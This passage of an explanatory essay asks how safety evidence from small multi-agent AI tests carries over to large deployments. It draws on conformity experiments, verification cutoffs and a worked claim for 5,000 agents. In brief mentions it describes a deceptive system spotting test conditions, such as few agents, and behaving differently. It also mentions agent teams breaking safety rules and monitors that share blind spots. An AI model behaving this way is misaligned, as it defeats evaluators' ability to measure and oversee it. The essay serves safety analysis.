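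The leaning is harder to fit because the measured leaning became weaker as the groups grew. Adding the formula A(x) with weight v gives h = v/(2β), so if β is constant, v would also have to fall with n. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that a longer list of opinions dilutes the agent's own preference. Since a weaker leaning is easier to override, they expect larger groups to be at least as likely to get stuck as groups of 50.

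### Why earlier large groups fell apart

Large groups failed to agree in an earlier version of this experiment. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked agents to choose between meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. When a group did not reach full agreement, the researchers split it by opinion and repeated the process. A group of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B kept splitting, but one of the resulting groups of 25 agents agreed quickly. The estimated limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

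Part of the difference from the 2026 results comes from the requirement that every agent agree. When nearly all of a group agrees, each agent still picks the other option with probability about e^(−2β), so a group of n has about n × e^(−2β) dissenters. This number is below one only if β is above ½ ln n, the threshold De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia use. With β = 2.5, groups larger than about 148 are unlikely to agree completely. Yet a group of 1,000 would have only about seven dissenters and could still get stuck on the wrong option.

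Conformity strength also fell with group size for most of the models in the 2024 experiments. For some, it fell below 1, where no lasting majority forms. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) measured it again with six models and found that the trend depends on the model. Conformity strength fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, with estimated limits of about 900 to 1,600 agents, but stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities at every size.

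Itkin attributes the decline to the models' difficulty reading long lists. All six models identified a majority of 75% at any size, but some missed small majorities in long lists. When Itkin added the totals to the prompt, GPT-4o's conformity strength stopped falling. But GPT-4o also showed no decline when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that list length made little difference in simple counting tasks. So the models may be able to count the opinions but not always do so when choosing their own.

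The studies used different prompts, options and ways of estimating β, so their exact limits can't be compared. But the newer models in these experiments generally follow majorities even in large groups. Their groups are therefore less likely to fall into disorder and more likely to get stuck on a majority's choice, so engineers can't count on the disorder seen in the 2024 groups as a safeguard.

### Identical agents with two options

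In the experiments by Flint et al. and De Marzo et al., all the agents in a group were copies of one model. Mixed groups can behave differently. If half the agents in the mean-field equation have conformity strength 2 and the other half ignore the group and choose at random, the equation becomes m = ½ tanh(2m). Its only solution is m = 0, so the group no longer has two stable states. Experiments with people also suggest that the mixture matters. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that AI agents influence the conventions people settle on, and that as the share of AI agents rises, the strength and content of the agreement can change in one direction and then back.

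Both sets of experiments also let any agent influence any other. Itkin tested the effect of local information, using simulated households that copied DeepSeek's economic decisions. When the households' errors about the economy were independent, a mean-field prediction of their average spending became more accurate in proportion to √n. When all the households in a community shared the same error, only adding communities made the prediction more accurate. The average behavior of 5,000 agents in five teams may therefore be about as hard to predict as that of five agents, if everyone in a team shares the same error.

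The recorded probabilities in the naming game seem to be a smaller problem. Flint and colleagues compared Phi-4's recorded probabilities with 1,000 actual answers for each of 64 possible memories. The two differed significantly for four memories, about as many as expected by chance. In three further comparisons, groups of live agents chose each word about as often as the simulated groups did. When agents could also give short reasons for their choices, larger groups again favoured one word more strongly, though it is not yet clear whether reversals also occur in that setting.

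The wording of the prompt matters more. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions and found the same S-shaped response each time, but β and h changed enough to move some opinion pairs into or out of the two-state region. Engineers would therefore have to measure both numbers with the prompt they plan to use. The experiments are also limited because they gave agents only two options, while agents doing real work can choose among many actions and check some of their choices against facts.

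### Tasks closer to real work

Experiments on more realistic tasks mostly report success rates, and these often fall as groups grow. In *CooperBench* (2026), agents write code in a shared project. On 46 tasks, groups of two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, groups of three 46.5% and groups of four 30.0%. The table compares these rates with two simple extrapolations from the two-agent rate. One assumes that each agent has an independent chance of making the task fail, and the other assumes that each pair of agents does.

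| Agents | Measured success | Independent agents | Independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 56.8% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 47.1% | 10.4% |

The measured rates lie between the two, so the test with two agents would not have predicted the result for four. The percentages are also rough because there were so few tasks.

As groups grow, their success rate can fall much more slowly than it would if each agent succeeded or failed independently. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of small Qwen models to agree on a number. With no hostile agents, groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. If each agent had the same independent chance of ending on the agreed number, the four-agent rate would imply a rate below 5% for 16 agents. Most failures occurred because the groups ran out of time, not because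 they agreed on an invalid number.

Group size can matter more on harder tasks. *Silo-Bench* (2026) spreads the information needed for a task across 2 to 100 agents. Success on the hardest tasks fell to zero with 50 or more agents, but on the easiest tasks it stayed above 40% with 100. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini became less efficient when the number of agents rose from 10 to 20. Size does not always matter. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of three and five agents averaged 0.789 and 0.798 after discussing a logic puzzle, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

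Some of these declines may come from limited computing budgets. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the number of exchanges rises steeply with the number of agents. If the total budget is fixed, each agent in a group larger than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning. Anyone comparing group sizes therefore needs to state whether the budget is fixed for each agent or for the whole group.

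Success rates are also an unreliable guide to safety, because a group that fails to coordinate may fail at harmful tasks too. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that agents which completed more of their tasks tended to follow safety rules less well. It also found more violations when several agents worked together than when one worked alone, and more than half of the agents committed at least one. Anthropic reports that teams of agents find more effective but less ethical solutions, even when training has aligned each agent individually.

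Comparing one agent with a team shows that interaction can make a system less safe, but it doesn't show how the violation rate changes between 5 agents and 50. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author of the naming-game study, recommends testing a range of sizes because behaviour can change qualitatively as the group grows.

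## Proofs of safety that hold for every number of agents

Testing a system at several sizes cannot rule out a failure at an untested size. Researchers in parameterised verification, a branch of computer science, instead try to prove that a system cannot reach a bad state however many agents it has. Such a proof concerns only whether the bad state is possible, so it needs no probabilities.

The basic tool is model checking, in which a program works through every state that a system can reach and looks for an unsafe one. Each check covers only one number of agents, and the number of states grows exponentially as agents are added. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, checked a system of simple robots that had 201 states with 2 robots, about 10²⁷ with 30 and about 10⁵⁷ with 60. With 90 robots, the program did not finish within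 an hour. A faster computer could check larger systems, but still only a finite number of sizes.

### Why no method works for every system

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that the general problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can tell for every system whether it is safe at all sizes. The idea is to turn a question about computer programs into a question about agents:

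1. Take any computer program and design a family of systems, one for each n. The system with n agents runs the program for n steps and enters a bad state if the program stops within those steps.
2. Each system is finite, so a model checker can settle whether it is safe.
3. All the systems are safe only if the program never stops. An algorithm that decided safety at all sizes would therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

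If the program stops after a million steps, every system with fewer than a million agents is safe and every larger one is unsafe.

Algorithms exist for restricted classes of systems. Researchers usually restrict how the agents communicate, for example by letting them pass a single token around a ring, or they restrict which properties the proof can cover. Many methods exclude statements about the next step, because these can be used to count the agents.

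Small changes to the question can also greatly affect the computing time. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020), in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols Is Easy*, study identical agents that interact in pairs. An algorithm can quickly decide whether a system of some size can reach a situation with at least one agent in a given state. For exactly one agent, the computing time can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. This question is harder because extra agents can violate the requirement of exactly one agent in the state, whereas they can't violate the requirement of at least one.

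### A bad state that needs three agents

Suppose an agent can delete a company's backups once it has approvals from two other agents. Every agent starts out fresh, which means that it has neither given nor received an approval. Agents meet in pairs and follow two rules:

- When two fresh agents meet, one can approve the other. The giver is then spent, and the receiver holds one approval.
- When an agent with one approval meets a fresh agent, the fresh agent can approve it. The giver is then spent, and the receiver holds two approvals, which is the bad state.

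With two agents, A can approve B, and then nothing more can happen because no fresh agent is left, so a test with two agents will find no problem however long it runs. With three agents, A and then C can approve B, which lets B delete the backups. The bad state is also reachable with any larger number of agents, because the extra agents can stay idle.

Three is therefore a cutoff for this property, so checking systems of up to three agents shows whether it holds for every larger size. We can identify the cutoff only by looking at the rules. If deletion required 50 approvals, the cutoff would be 51, and every test with 50 agents or fewer would pass.

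Sometimes two sizes are enough to show that a danger exists at all large sizes. Balasubramanian and colleagues use Horn and Sangnier's lemma that if n agents can all end up in one particular state, such as "compromised", and n + 1 agents can too, then so can any number from n² upwards. For example, if three agents can all become compromised and so can four, then any population of nine or more can split into groups of three and four that each become compromised separately. They also prove that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such a cutoff exists, but only if all the agents have the same role. With one special leader, the problem is again harder than any fixed tower of exponentials.

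### Reading the cutoff off the property

Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe a class of systems in which the cutoff is simply the number of agents that the property mentions. The class has four main conditions:

- All agents are copies of one template with finitely many states.
- At each step, either one agent acts alone or all agents perform the same action together.
- An agent's next state depends only on its current state and its own action, and it can always do nothing.
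- The property is about all possible runs of the system and does not refer to the next step.

Under these conditions, a property of any k different agents holds in every system of k or more agents if and only if it holds in the system with exactly k. The proof shows that the k agents can behave in the same ways in the small system as in a larger one. To go from the larger system to the small one, we delete the extra agents, which we can do because the remaining k never depended on them. To go from the small system to a larger one, we let every extra agent copy agent 1. The extra agents are then ready for a joint action whenever agent 1 is, so they never block it.

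In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's example, each robot moves along its own track and stops when its sensor reads 3 or more. The sensor can be wrong by one position, and the target region runs from position 2 to position 4. The property "a robot that enters the target region never leaves it" mentions one robot, so checking it with one robot proves it for any number. The property "a robot that has stopped knows that every other robot is in the target region" mentions two robots. The program confirmed it with two robots in less than 0.1 seconds, which proves it for every larger number too. The robots do not know whether the others have also stopped, because their sensors may give different readings.

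The backup example is outside this class because its agents interact in pairs. The property "A never holds two approvals" mentions only one agent, but its cutoff is three. Teams of AI agents that message one another are also outside the class because they interact in pairs.

### Searching backwards from the bad state

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method that doesn't need a cutoff. They describe the agents with arrays, which are lists that have one entry per agent and no fixed length. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, then searches backwards from the bad state. In the backup example, the search would go as follows:

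1. In the bad state, some agent holds two approvals.
2. One step earlier, some agent holds one approval and another agent is fresh.
3. One step before that, three agents are fresh.
4. All agents are fresh at the start, so a system with three agents can reach the bad state.

The search therefore finds both the danger and the number of agents needed to cause it. The system is safe at every size if going back another step adds no new states and none of the states found is a starting state.

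How reliable the result is depends on how the agents take turns:

| How agents act | Result "safe" | Result "unsafe" | Does the search always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any group of agents may act at each step (interleaved) | Correct | Correct | Yes, if the rules and the bad state never compare one agent's variables with another's |
| Every agent that can act must act (concurrent) | Correct | May be a false alarm | No guarantee |

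In both cases, the search finds every real danger after finitely many steps, but on a safe system it may run forever. False alarms occur because the method can stop tracking some agents, as if they had left the system.

Turn-taking can also decide whether a system is safe at all. In an example from Felli and colleagues, robots attack a position they can reach through either of two waypoints. A cannon blocks one waypoint and fires at any robots in the other. In the concurrent version, a shot destroys every robot at that waypoint, so the defence works against any number of attackers. In the interleaved version, a shot is certain to destroy only one robot. The defence then stops a single attacker, but one of two attackers can get through, or two of three.

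### Why a cutoff does not settle a probability

Suppose the agents in the backup example meet in random pairs and give an approval whenever the rules allow it. The table shows the probability that some agent eventually gets two approvals.

| Agents | Can an agent get two approvals? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 5 | Yes | 1 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.88 |
| 7 | Yes | 1 |
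| 8 | Yes | 0.96 |

If the number of agents is even, they may all pair off, leaving no fresh agent to give a second approval. If it is odd, one fresh agent is always left over. Checking systems with up to three agents is enough to tell whether the bad state is possible, but not whether its probability is at most 0.9. The probability is at most 0.9 for two, four and six agents, but higher for three, five and every number from seven upwards.

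To prove a cutoff for whether a bad state can happen, we only need to match each run of a large system with some run of a small one, because a single bad run makes the bad state possible. The probability of a bad state is the sum of the probabilities of all the bad runs, and both the number of these runs and their individual probabilities change with n, so matching individual runs is not enough. Lomuscio and Pirovano (2022), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, knew of no cutoff results for systems with probabilities.

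Instead, they calculate an upper bound that holds at every size. Their model tracks the exact states of the few agents that the property mentions. For the others, it records only which states contain at least one agent, not how many. This model is finite, and every run of every larger system corresponds to one of its runs. The highest probability of the bad event in this model, over all orders of moves, is therefore an upper bound for all larger systems. If the bound is low enough, only a few small systems remain to be checked directly. If it is too high, the method is inconclusive, because the true probabilities may be lower.

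In one of Lomuscio and Pirovano's examples, robots try to stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have sensors that can be wrong by up to two positions, with all five readings equally likely. These robots stop when they read 20 or more and signal the robots without sensors to stop too. Lomuscio and Pirovano calculated the highest probability that a given robot without a sensor stops outside the target region. This probability rises with the number of robots that have sensors, and the upper bound that holds for systems of every size is 1.

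At position 18, a sensor gives a reading of 20 with probability 0.2, which makes the robot signal too early. If each robot takes one reading there, the probability that at least one of seven signals too early is 1 − 0.8⁷ = 0.79, and this tends to 1 as the number of robots grows. The bound of 1 is therefore the best possible that holds for every number of robots, but it doesn't help engineers decide how many robots they can safely use.

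### Allowing for faulty agents

The same approach can include faults. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) describes robots that collect food, with a fault that makes them drop it with some probability each time they move. Lomuscio and Pirovano calculated an upper bound on the probability that a swarm of any size brings home at least two units within a given time. The bound falls as the fault becomes more likely and is zero if robots always drop the food. They conclude that the swarm has some resilience to the fault, but an upper bound on success can only show what the fault makes unlikely or impossible. They would need a lower bound to guarantee success.

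In models without probabilities, researchers can ask what share of faulty agents a system tolerates. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) gives a sound and complete method for checking whether a property holds for every number of agents as long as the faulty share stays below a given threshold. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) presents a method for computing the largest tolerable share automatically.

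### Controllers trained with 8 agents and used with 1,024

In robotics, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained controllers to learn safe behaviour with 8 agents and used them with up to 1,024. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, added a theorem on when a controller trained with a few agents is safe to use with many more.

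Their method uses a graph control barrier function, h, which assigns each agent a number based on its own state and those of its neighbours. It must meet two conditions:

- If h is at least 0 for every agent, no agent is touching another agent or an obstacle.
- The controller can always keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The researchers used α(h) = h in their experiments. With this choice, h shrinks no faster than e^(−t), so if agents start with h at or above 0, it never falls below 0 and they never collide.

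The function depends only on what is within an agent's sensing radius, and only a limited number of agents fit there without colliding. The conditions therefore apply to small neighbourhoods, however large the whole group is. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single function that meets these conditions everywhere prevents collisions among any number of agents.

The theorem does not show that a trained controller meets these conditions. Both h and the controller are neural networks, and training penalises violations only in sampled situations. The networks may still violate the conditions elsewhere, so the safety of 1,024 agents has been measured but not proven.

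In one set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of agents from 8 to 1,024 in a fixed space. The highest density was 8 to 32 times the training density, depending on the type of vehicle. In dense conditions, GCBF+ had the best safety rate of the methods compared, but fewer agents reached their goals as density rose, probably because they blocked one another more often. For vehicles with complicated dynamics, such as small drones, Zhang and colleagues report that over 55% of agents both avoided collisions and reached their goals.

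In another test, 256 and 1,024 agents moved among 128 obstacles in two dimensions, with the same density of agents. More than 98% of agents succeeded in each case. This suggests that density matters more than the total number, as we would expect if an agent's safety depends on its neighbourhood. However, the obstacles were sparser in the larger space, which made the task easier.

These rates measure the share of agents that stay safe, not the share of runs without a collision. If each agent had an independent 0.1% chance of hitting an obstacle, the safety rate would be 99.9%, but a run with 1,024 agents would have only a 36% chance of having no collisions.

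Later work extends the method. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses geometric symmetries to help controllers learn from less data. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) adapts the barrier function to teams of robots with different abilities, but still trains it on sampled situations. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ to carry out more complex plans. Its scalability analysis leaves out obstacles because they are known to cause deadlocks.

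### What can we prove about AI agents?

All these proofs need an exact model of the agents. Engineers can write equations of motion for a drone, but nobody has comparable rules for predicting what a language model will do in each situation. The naming-game experiments in the previous section came close to an exact model, because Flint and colleagues could tabulate each model's choices for every possible memory. An agent that reads documents and writes code has far too many possible histories for such a table, and even a complete table would contain only estimated probabilities.

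Engineers can instead model the software around the agents and assume that an agent might do anything the software permits. The backup example does this, since it makes no assumption about why one agent approves another. If the engineers change the rules so that the second approval must come from a human and no agent can forge it, then no number of agents can delete the backups on their own, whichever language model they run on.

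This approach works best for actions that software can block, such as deleting files or making payments. It is much less useful if the harm depends on what an agent writes, because software can't block every harmful message without also blocking useful ones. The model used in the proof also has to include everything the software allows. For example, if agents can start new agents, two agents can create a third approver, and a proof that assumes a fixed number of agents no longer applies.

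## From a test with few agents to a claim about many

A proof that covers every number of agents needs exact rules, which engineers seldom have for language models. More often they have test results from a small system and an argument that the results carry over. Suppose the tests used n agents and the planned system has N. The argument has four premises:

1. With n agents, the unsafe event had probability at most p.
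2. The system with N agents belongs to the same model family, so that only the number of agents differs.
3. In that family, the probability of the event does not rise between n and N.
4. The event in the test is the event that matters with N agents.

If all four are true, the probability with N agents is at most p. The model need not be projective. This probability must not rise as agents join, but it may fall, and other probabilities may change in any way.

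Doubts about the four premises add up. If engineers are 90% sure of each one, then in the worst case they can be only 60% sure that all four are true.

### What a clean test shows

A test without failures gives an upper bound on the failure probability p, and the bound depends on the number of independent runs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene. They infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. At 95% confidence, however, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million miles.

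More runs do not help if the agents can tell that they are in a test and behave differently because of it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could look for features that only the test environment has. A small number of agents may be one such feature. If deployed systems have thousands of agents, an agent that finds only 19 others has some reason to suspect a test.

Engineers can make a small test look larger to the agents by showing them a directory of 5,000 names or by replaying messages from a larger system. They can also hire people to attack the system, but attackers may miss serious flaws. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

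### When the larger system is a different system

Agents may change their behaviour when they see a larger group. In the experiments on conformity, some models followed majorities less closely as groups grew. A prediction that assumes one fixed conformity strength could therefore be right for 20 agents and wrong for 5,000.

One reply is to treat group size as an input to each agent's behaviour, measure the response at several sizes and fit a curve, but the curve is a guess beyond the largest size measured. Controlling what the agents see is safer. If each agent reads ten messages however large the system is, and nothing in them depends on the total number of agents, the agent cannot react to that total. This fails if size affects the agents through something they share, such as a server that slows down under load.

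People can change their behaviour too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the bound for the self-driving car may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Drivers would presumably get used to them faster with more of them on the road, so if a successful test leads to more of these cars, its result could become obsolete.

Roles cause a different problem, because a lead and a helper are not exchangeable. Suppose an attacker takes over a given lead with probability 0.01 per day and, through it, all of its helpers. A team of one lead and 19 helpers can grow to 5,000 agents in two ways:

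| System | At least one agent compromised | More than half compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lead, 19 helpers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 lead, 4,999 helpers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 250 leads with 19 helpers each, independent attacks | 0.92 | below 10^(−170) |

The best reply is to give each role its own population size and treat agents as exchangeable only within a role. Anyone making a safety claim then has to specify how the system will grow as well as how large it will be. Under one growth plan in the table, the risk of a first compromise rises from 0.01 to 0.92, while under the other neither probability changes.

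### Trends, limits and finite sizes

The premise that the probability does not rise is the hardest to support with tests. In one earlier example, the breach probability rises until there are 18 agents and then falls. In another, two models agree on populations of up to 50 but give opposite answers for 100. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists phase transitions among the ways interacting agents can become unstable.

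Real systems have finitely many agents, so a theorem about the limit as n grows gives no bound for 5,000 agents unless the rate of convergence is known. If the limit for a dangerous event is 1, engineers can conclude at most that the risk must rise at some point.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar distinction when they rank methods of verification from 0 to 10. A method that would cover every possible input if it ran forever reaches level 6 or 7. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, which requires a bound on how much remains unchecked after a finite time. Here computing time grows instead of the number of agents, but in both cases a limit alone gives no assurance about any finite value.

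The best support for this premise is a fact about how the system works, for example that each agent interacts with a fixed number of others, or that the software blocks the dangerous action whatever the system's size. The premise fails if each agent reads messages from all the others, because each new agent can then introduce errors.

### The event can change as the system grows

As the number of agents grows, the probability that any given agent fails can stay the same while the probability that at least one fails rises sharply. Engineers who test one of these events and make a claim about the other are making a claim about something they did not test.

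The same words can also describe different events depending on the number of agents. "Five per cent of the agents are compromised" means one agent out of 20 but 250 out of 5,000. Some harms are impossible in a small test. If each agent can spend up to $1,000, 20 agents can lose at most $20,000, while 5,000 agents can lose up to $5 million.

Engineers can avoid this by defining the event by its harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set limits on the yearly rate of accidents of a given severity. The period matters as much as the number of agents, since a daily risk of 0.001, independent from day to day, becomes 0.22 over 250 working days.

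### When nobody knows how many agents there will be

An operator may not know N in advance, especially if agents can start other agents. Open-universe models handle this by making the number of objects random. According to *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), the term refers to models that set no upper limit on this number. In BLOG, a modelling language that Milch, Russell and others introduced in 2005, a model first generates the objects and then their properties. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) gives the example of an urn in which the number of balls follows a Poisson distribution with mean 6.

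The risk is then an average over the possible sizes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a system will have 200 agents with probability 0.95 and 50,000 with probability 0.05, and each agent fails independently with probability 0.00001. The probability that at least one agent fails is 0.002 in the smaller system and 0.39 in the larger one. The average is 0.022, and 91% of it comes from the larger size, even though that size is unlikely.

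This is a reason for caution about the common shortcut of ignoring improbable sizes to save computation. *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models* (2020) proposes doing so, for example by keeping only the sizes that make up about 95% of the distribution. In its example, 500 objects is the most probable size and 2,000 has a probability of about 0.0000004, so leaving out 2,000 hardly changes the result. In the example with agents, the shortcut would remove the larger size and give a risk of 0.002 instead of 0.022. The error cannot exceed the total probability of the ignored sizes, so for a safety target of 0.01 that total should be far below 0.01.

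The number of agents can also depend on what they do. Open-universe models allow this because the existence of an object can depend on earlier objects. If each agent starts r new agents on average and r is below 1, a system that begins with 20 agents will have an expected total of 20/(1 − r). That is 40 agents for r = 0.5, 200 for r = 0.9 and 5,000 for r = 0.996. If r is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. A small error in r can therefore invalidate a claim about the number of agents.

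The agents may also be hard to count, for example when two entries in a log might come from two agents or from one agent that restarted. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012) presents a faster way to calculate with models in which the number and identity of objects are uncertain.

If an upper bound on a probability holds at every possible size, it also holds when the size is unknown, because the probability is then an average over the possible sizes, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. Conclusions about evidence need more care. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) discusses whether seeing a black raven supports "all ravens are black". It argues that relations that hold at every fixed size also hold when the size is unknown, as long as the evidence does not change beliefs about the size.

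Suppose a system has either 20 or 5,000 agents, with equal probability, and the operator learns whether it finished its work early:

| Agents | Probability of finishing early | Breach if early | Breach if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Unknown | 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.029 |

Finishing early is a good sign at either size, but it is a bad sign for an operator who does not know the size, because it suggests that the system is large.

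Modellers can sometimes use a few generic objects to stand in for all the unknown ones. The method in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) applies the rules to the known objects and these generic ones. The number of generic objects equals the deepest nesting of "every" and "some" in the rules, so it does not grow with the population.

The simplest solution is often to use software to cap the number of agents. Engineers then only need to show that the risk is acceptable for every number of agents up to the cap, without estimating how likely each number is.

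### Guaranteed safe AI and the number of agents

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in safety-critical AI. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of violating the specification. The number of agents matters in all three:

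- **World model:** It has to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of caution. In the example of a self-driving car, it contains the other "agents and objects in the scenario". If it contains three other cars, the proof does not cover thirty.
- **Specification:** It has to say whether the limit applies to each agent or to the whole population.
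- **Verifier:** It has to cover every size that the world model allows, or the guarantee has to name the sizes it covers.

The proposal distinguishes uncertainty that people can express as probabilities from uncertainty that they cannot. Uncertainty about the number of agents can be of either kind. If operators have good records, they can use a probability distribution over the number of agents, as in an open-universe model. If they do not, the verifier can check every number in a range and report the worst result. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in a similar way, with the world model listing possible behaviours and the verifier checking each one.

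Errors in the world model can also accumulate with the number of agents. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose instead that the model can be wrong about each agent at each step, with ε equal to one in a million. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.98 for 20 agents. For 5,000 agents, the lower bound is 0.007, which is almost no assurance.

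A common objection to such guarantees is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans shows that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

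The reply about dangerous plans is less convincing for large groups. A group can get stuck on a harmful choice or overload a shared service without any agent having planned it, so the failure is not evidence that anyone could have predicted it. Making assumptions explicit lets a reader see whether the model allows for 20 agents or 5,000, but it does not show that the assumptions are true.

Independence is one assumption to check. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two independent monitors that each miss one attack in 100 would both miss the same attack one time in 10,000. If the monitors run on the same language model and miss the same attacks, both miss one attack in 100.

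Critics who think the full programme is too ambitious could still accept some of its smaller goals, such as hardware with a provable limit on its use. A verified cap on the number of agents would be a guarantee of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is wrong, with a safe backup ready to take over. To check a claim about group size, the monitor could first count the agents.

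### What current practice says about numbers

Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They called for tests with many agents and for studies of how well such tests match real deployments. Several organisations have since warned against inferring that a group of agents is safe because each member is. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* applies this warning to organisations that control all their own agents. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests on a live platform with more than 100 agents and concludes that one agent's reliability does not predict how the network behaves.

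*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states more strongly that the dynamics of groups "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This is true of tests that record only whether an agent refuses a harmful request. But in the naming game, researchers measured how single agents respond to what others have said and used the results to predict what groups would do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) more cautiously leaves open the question of when a group is more or less reliable than its members.

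Guidance on how many agents to test is harder to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of its ten principles, "multi-agent stability", is that those who deploy agents should test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation, and should test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. The principle does not specify how many agents a test should include or how far a result extends beyond the tested size.

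Limits on agents during operation are more concrete. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic's Managed Agents framework sets hard limits on how many agents can run at once in a session and how many times agents can delegate work onwards. Such a limit supports a safety claim only if engineers have evidence for sizes up to the limit.

Developers' summaries of their tests give little information about group size. In July 2026, Anthropic listed orchestrating several agents among its capability tests for Claude Opus 5, not among its safety tests. Its September summary of agent safety tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers malicious use, influence operations and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads), but does not give the number of agents.

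Legal duties to reassess a system focus on the period after its release. According to Casper and Mindermann, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing risks once the models are on the market. The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems after deployment. Singapore's framework for agents calls for assurance that a system still works as expected after "changes in the environment". An increase from 200 agents to 5,000 could count as such a change, but as Casper and Mindermann describe them, none of these duties specifies a number of agents that would require repeating the tests.

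### A worked claim for 5,000 agents

Suppose a company wants 5,000 agents to answer its customers' emails. The agents work in teams of ten, and the software blocks messages between teams. Engineers have tested the system with 20, 50 and 200 agents, for 300 simulated working days at each size and with different emails every day. No agent sent one customer's data to another customer. The company could make the following claim:

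| Part of the claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Event | On a given working day, at least one agent sends one customer's data to another | The tests recorded the same event |
| Range of sizes | 200 to 5,000 agents | The tests cover only 200 |
| Interaction pattern | Closed teams of ten | Engineers can test or prove that the software blocks other messages |
| Ground for stability | Twenty teams behave in the same way whether or not other teams are running | The design of the system, not the test results |
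| Probability | At most 0.01 with 200 agents and 0.25 with 5,000, at 95% confidence | The tests for 200 agents; the tests and the ground for stability for 5,000 |
| Repeat testing | At 1,000 agents, before exceeding 5,000, and after any change to the model, team size or message rules | The engineers' judgement |

The bound for 5,000 agents takes three steps:

1. By the rule of three, 300 days without a leak give a bound of 3/300, or 0.01, for 200 agents.
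2. Because the teams are closed, any 20 teams in the larger system should have the same leak probability as the 20 teams in the test.
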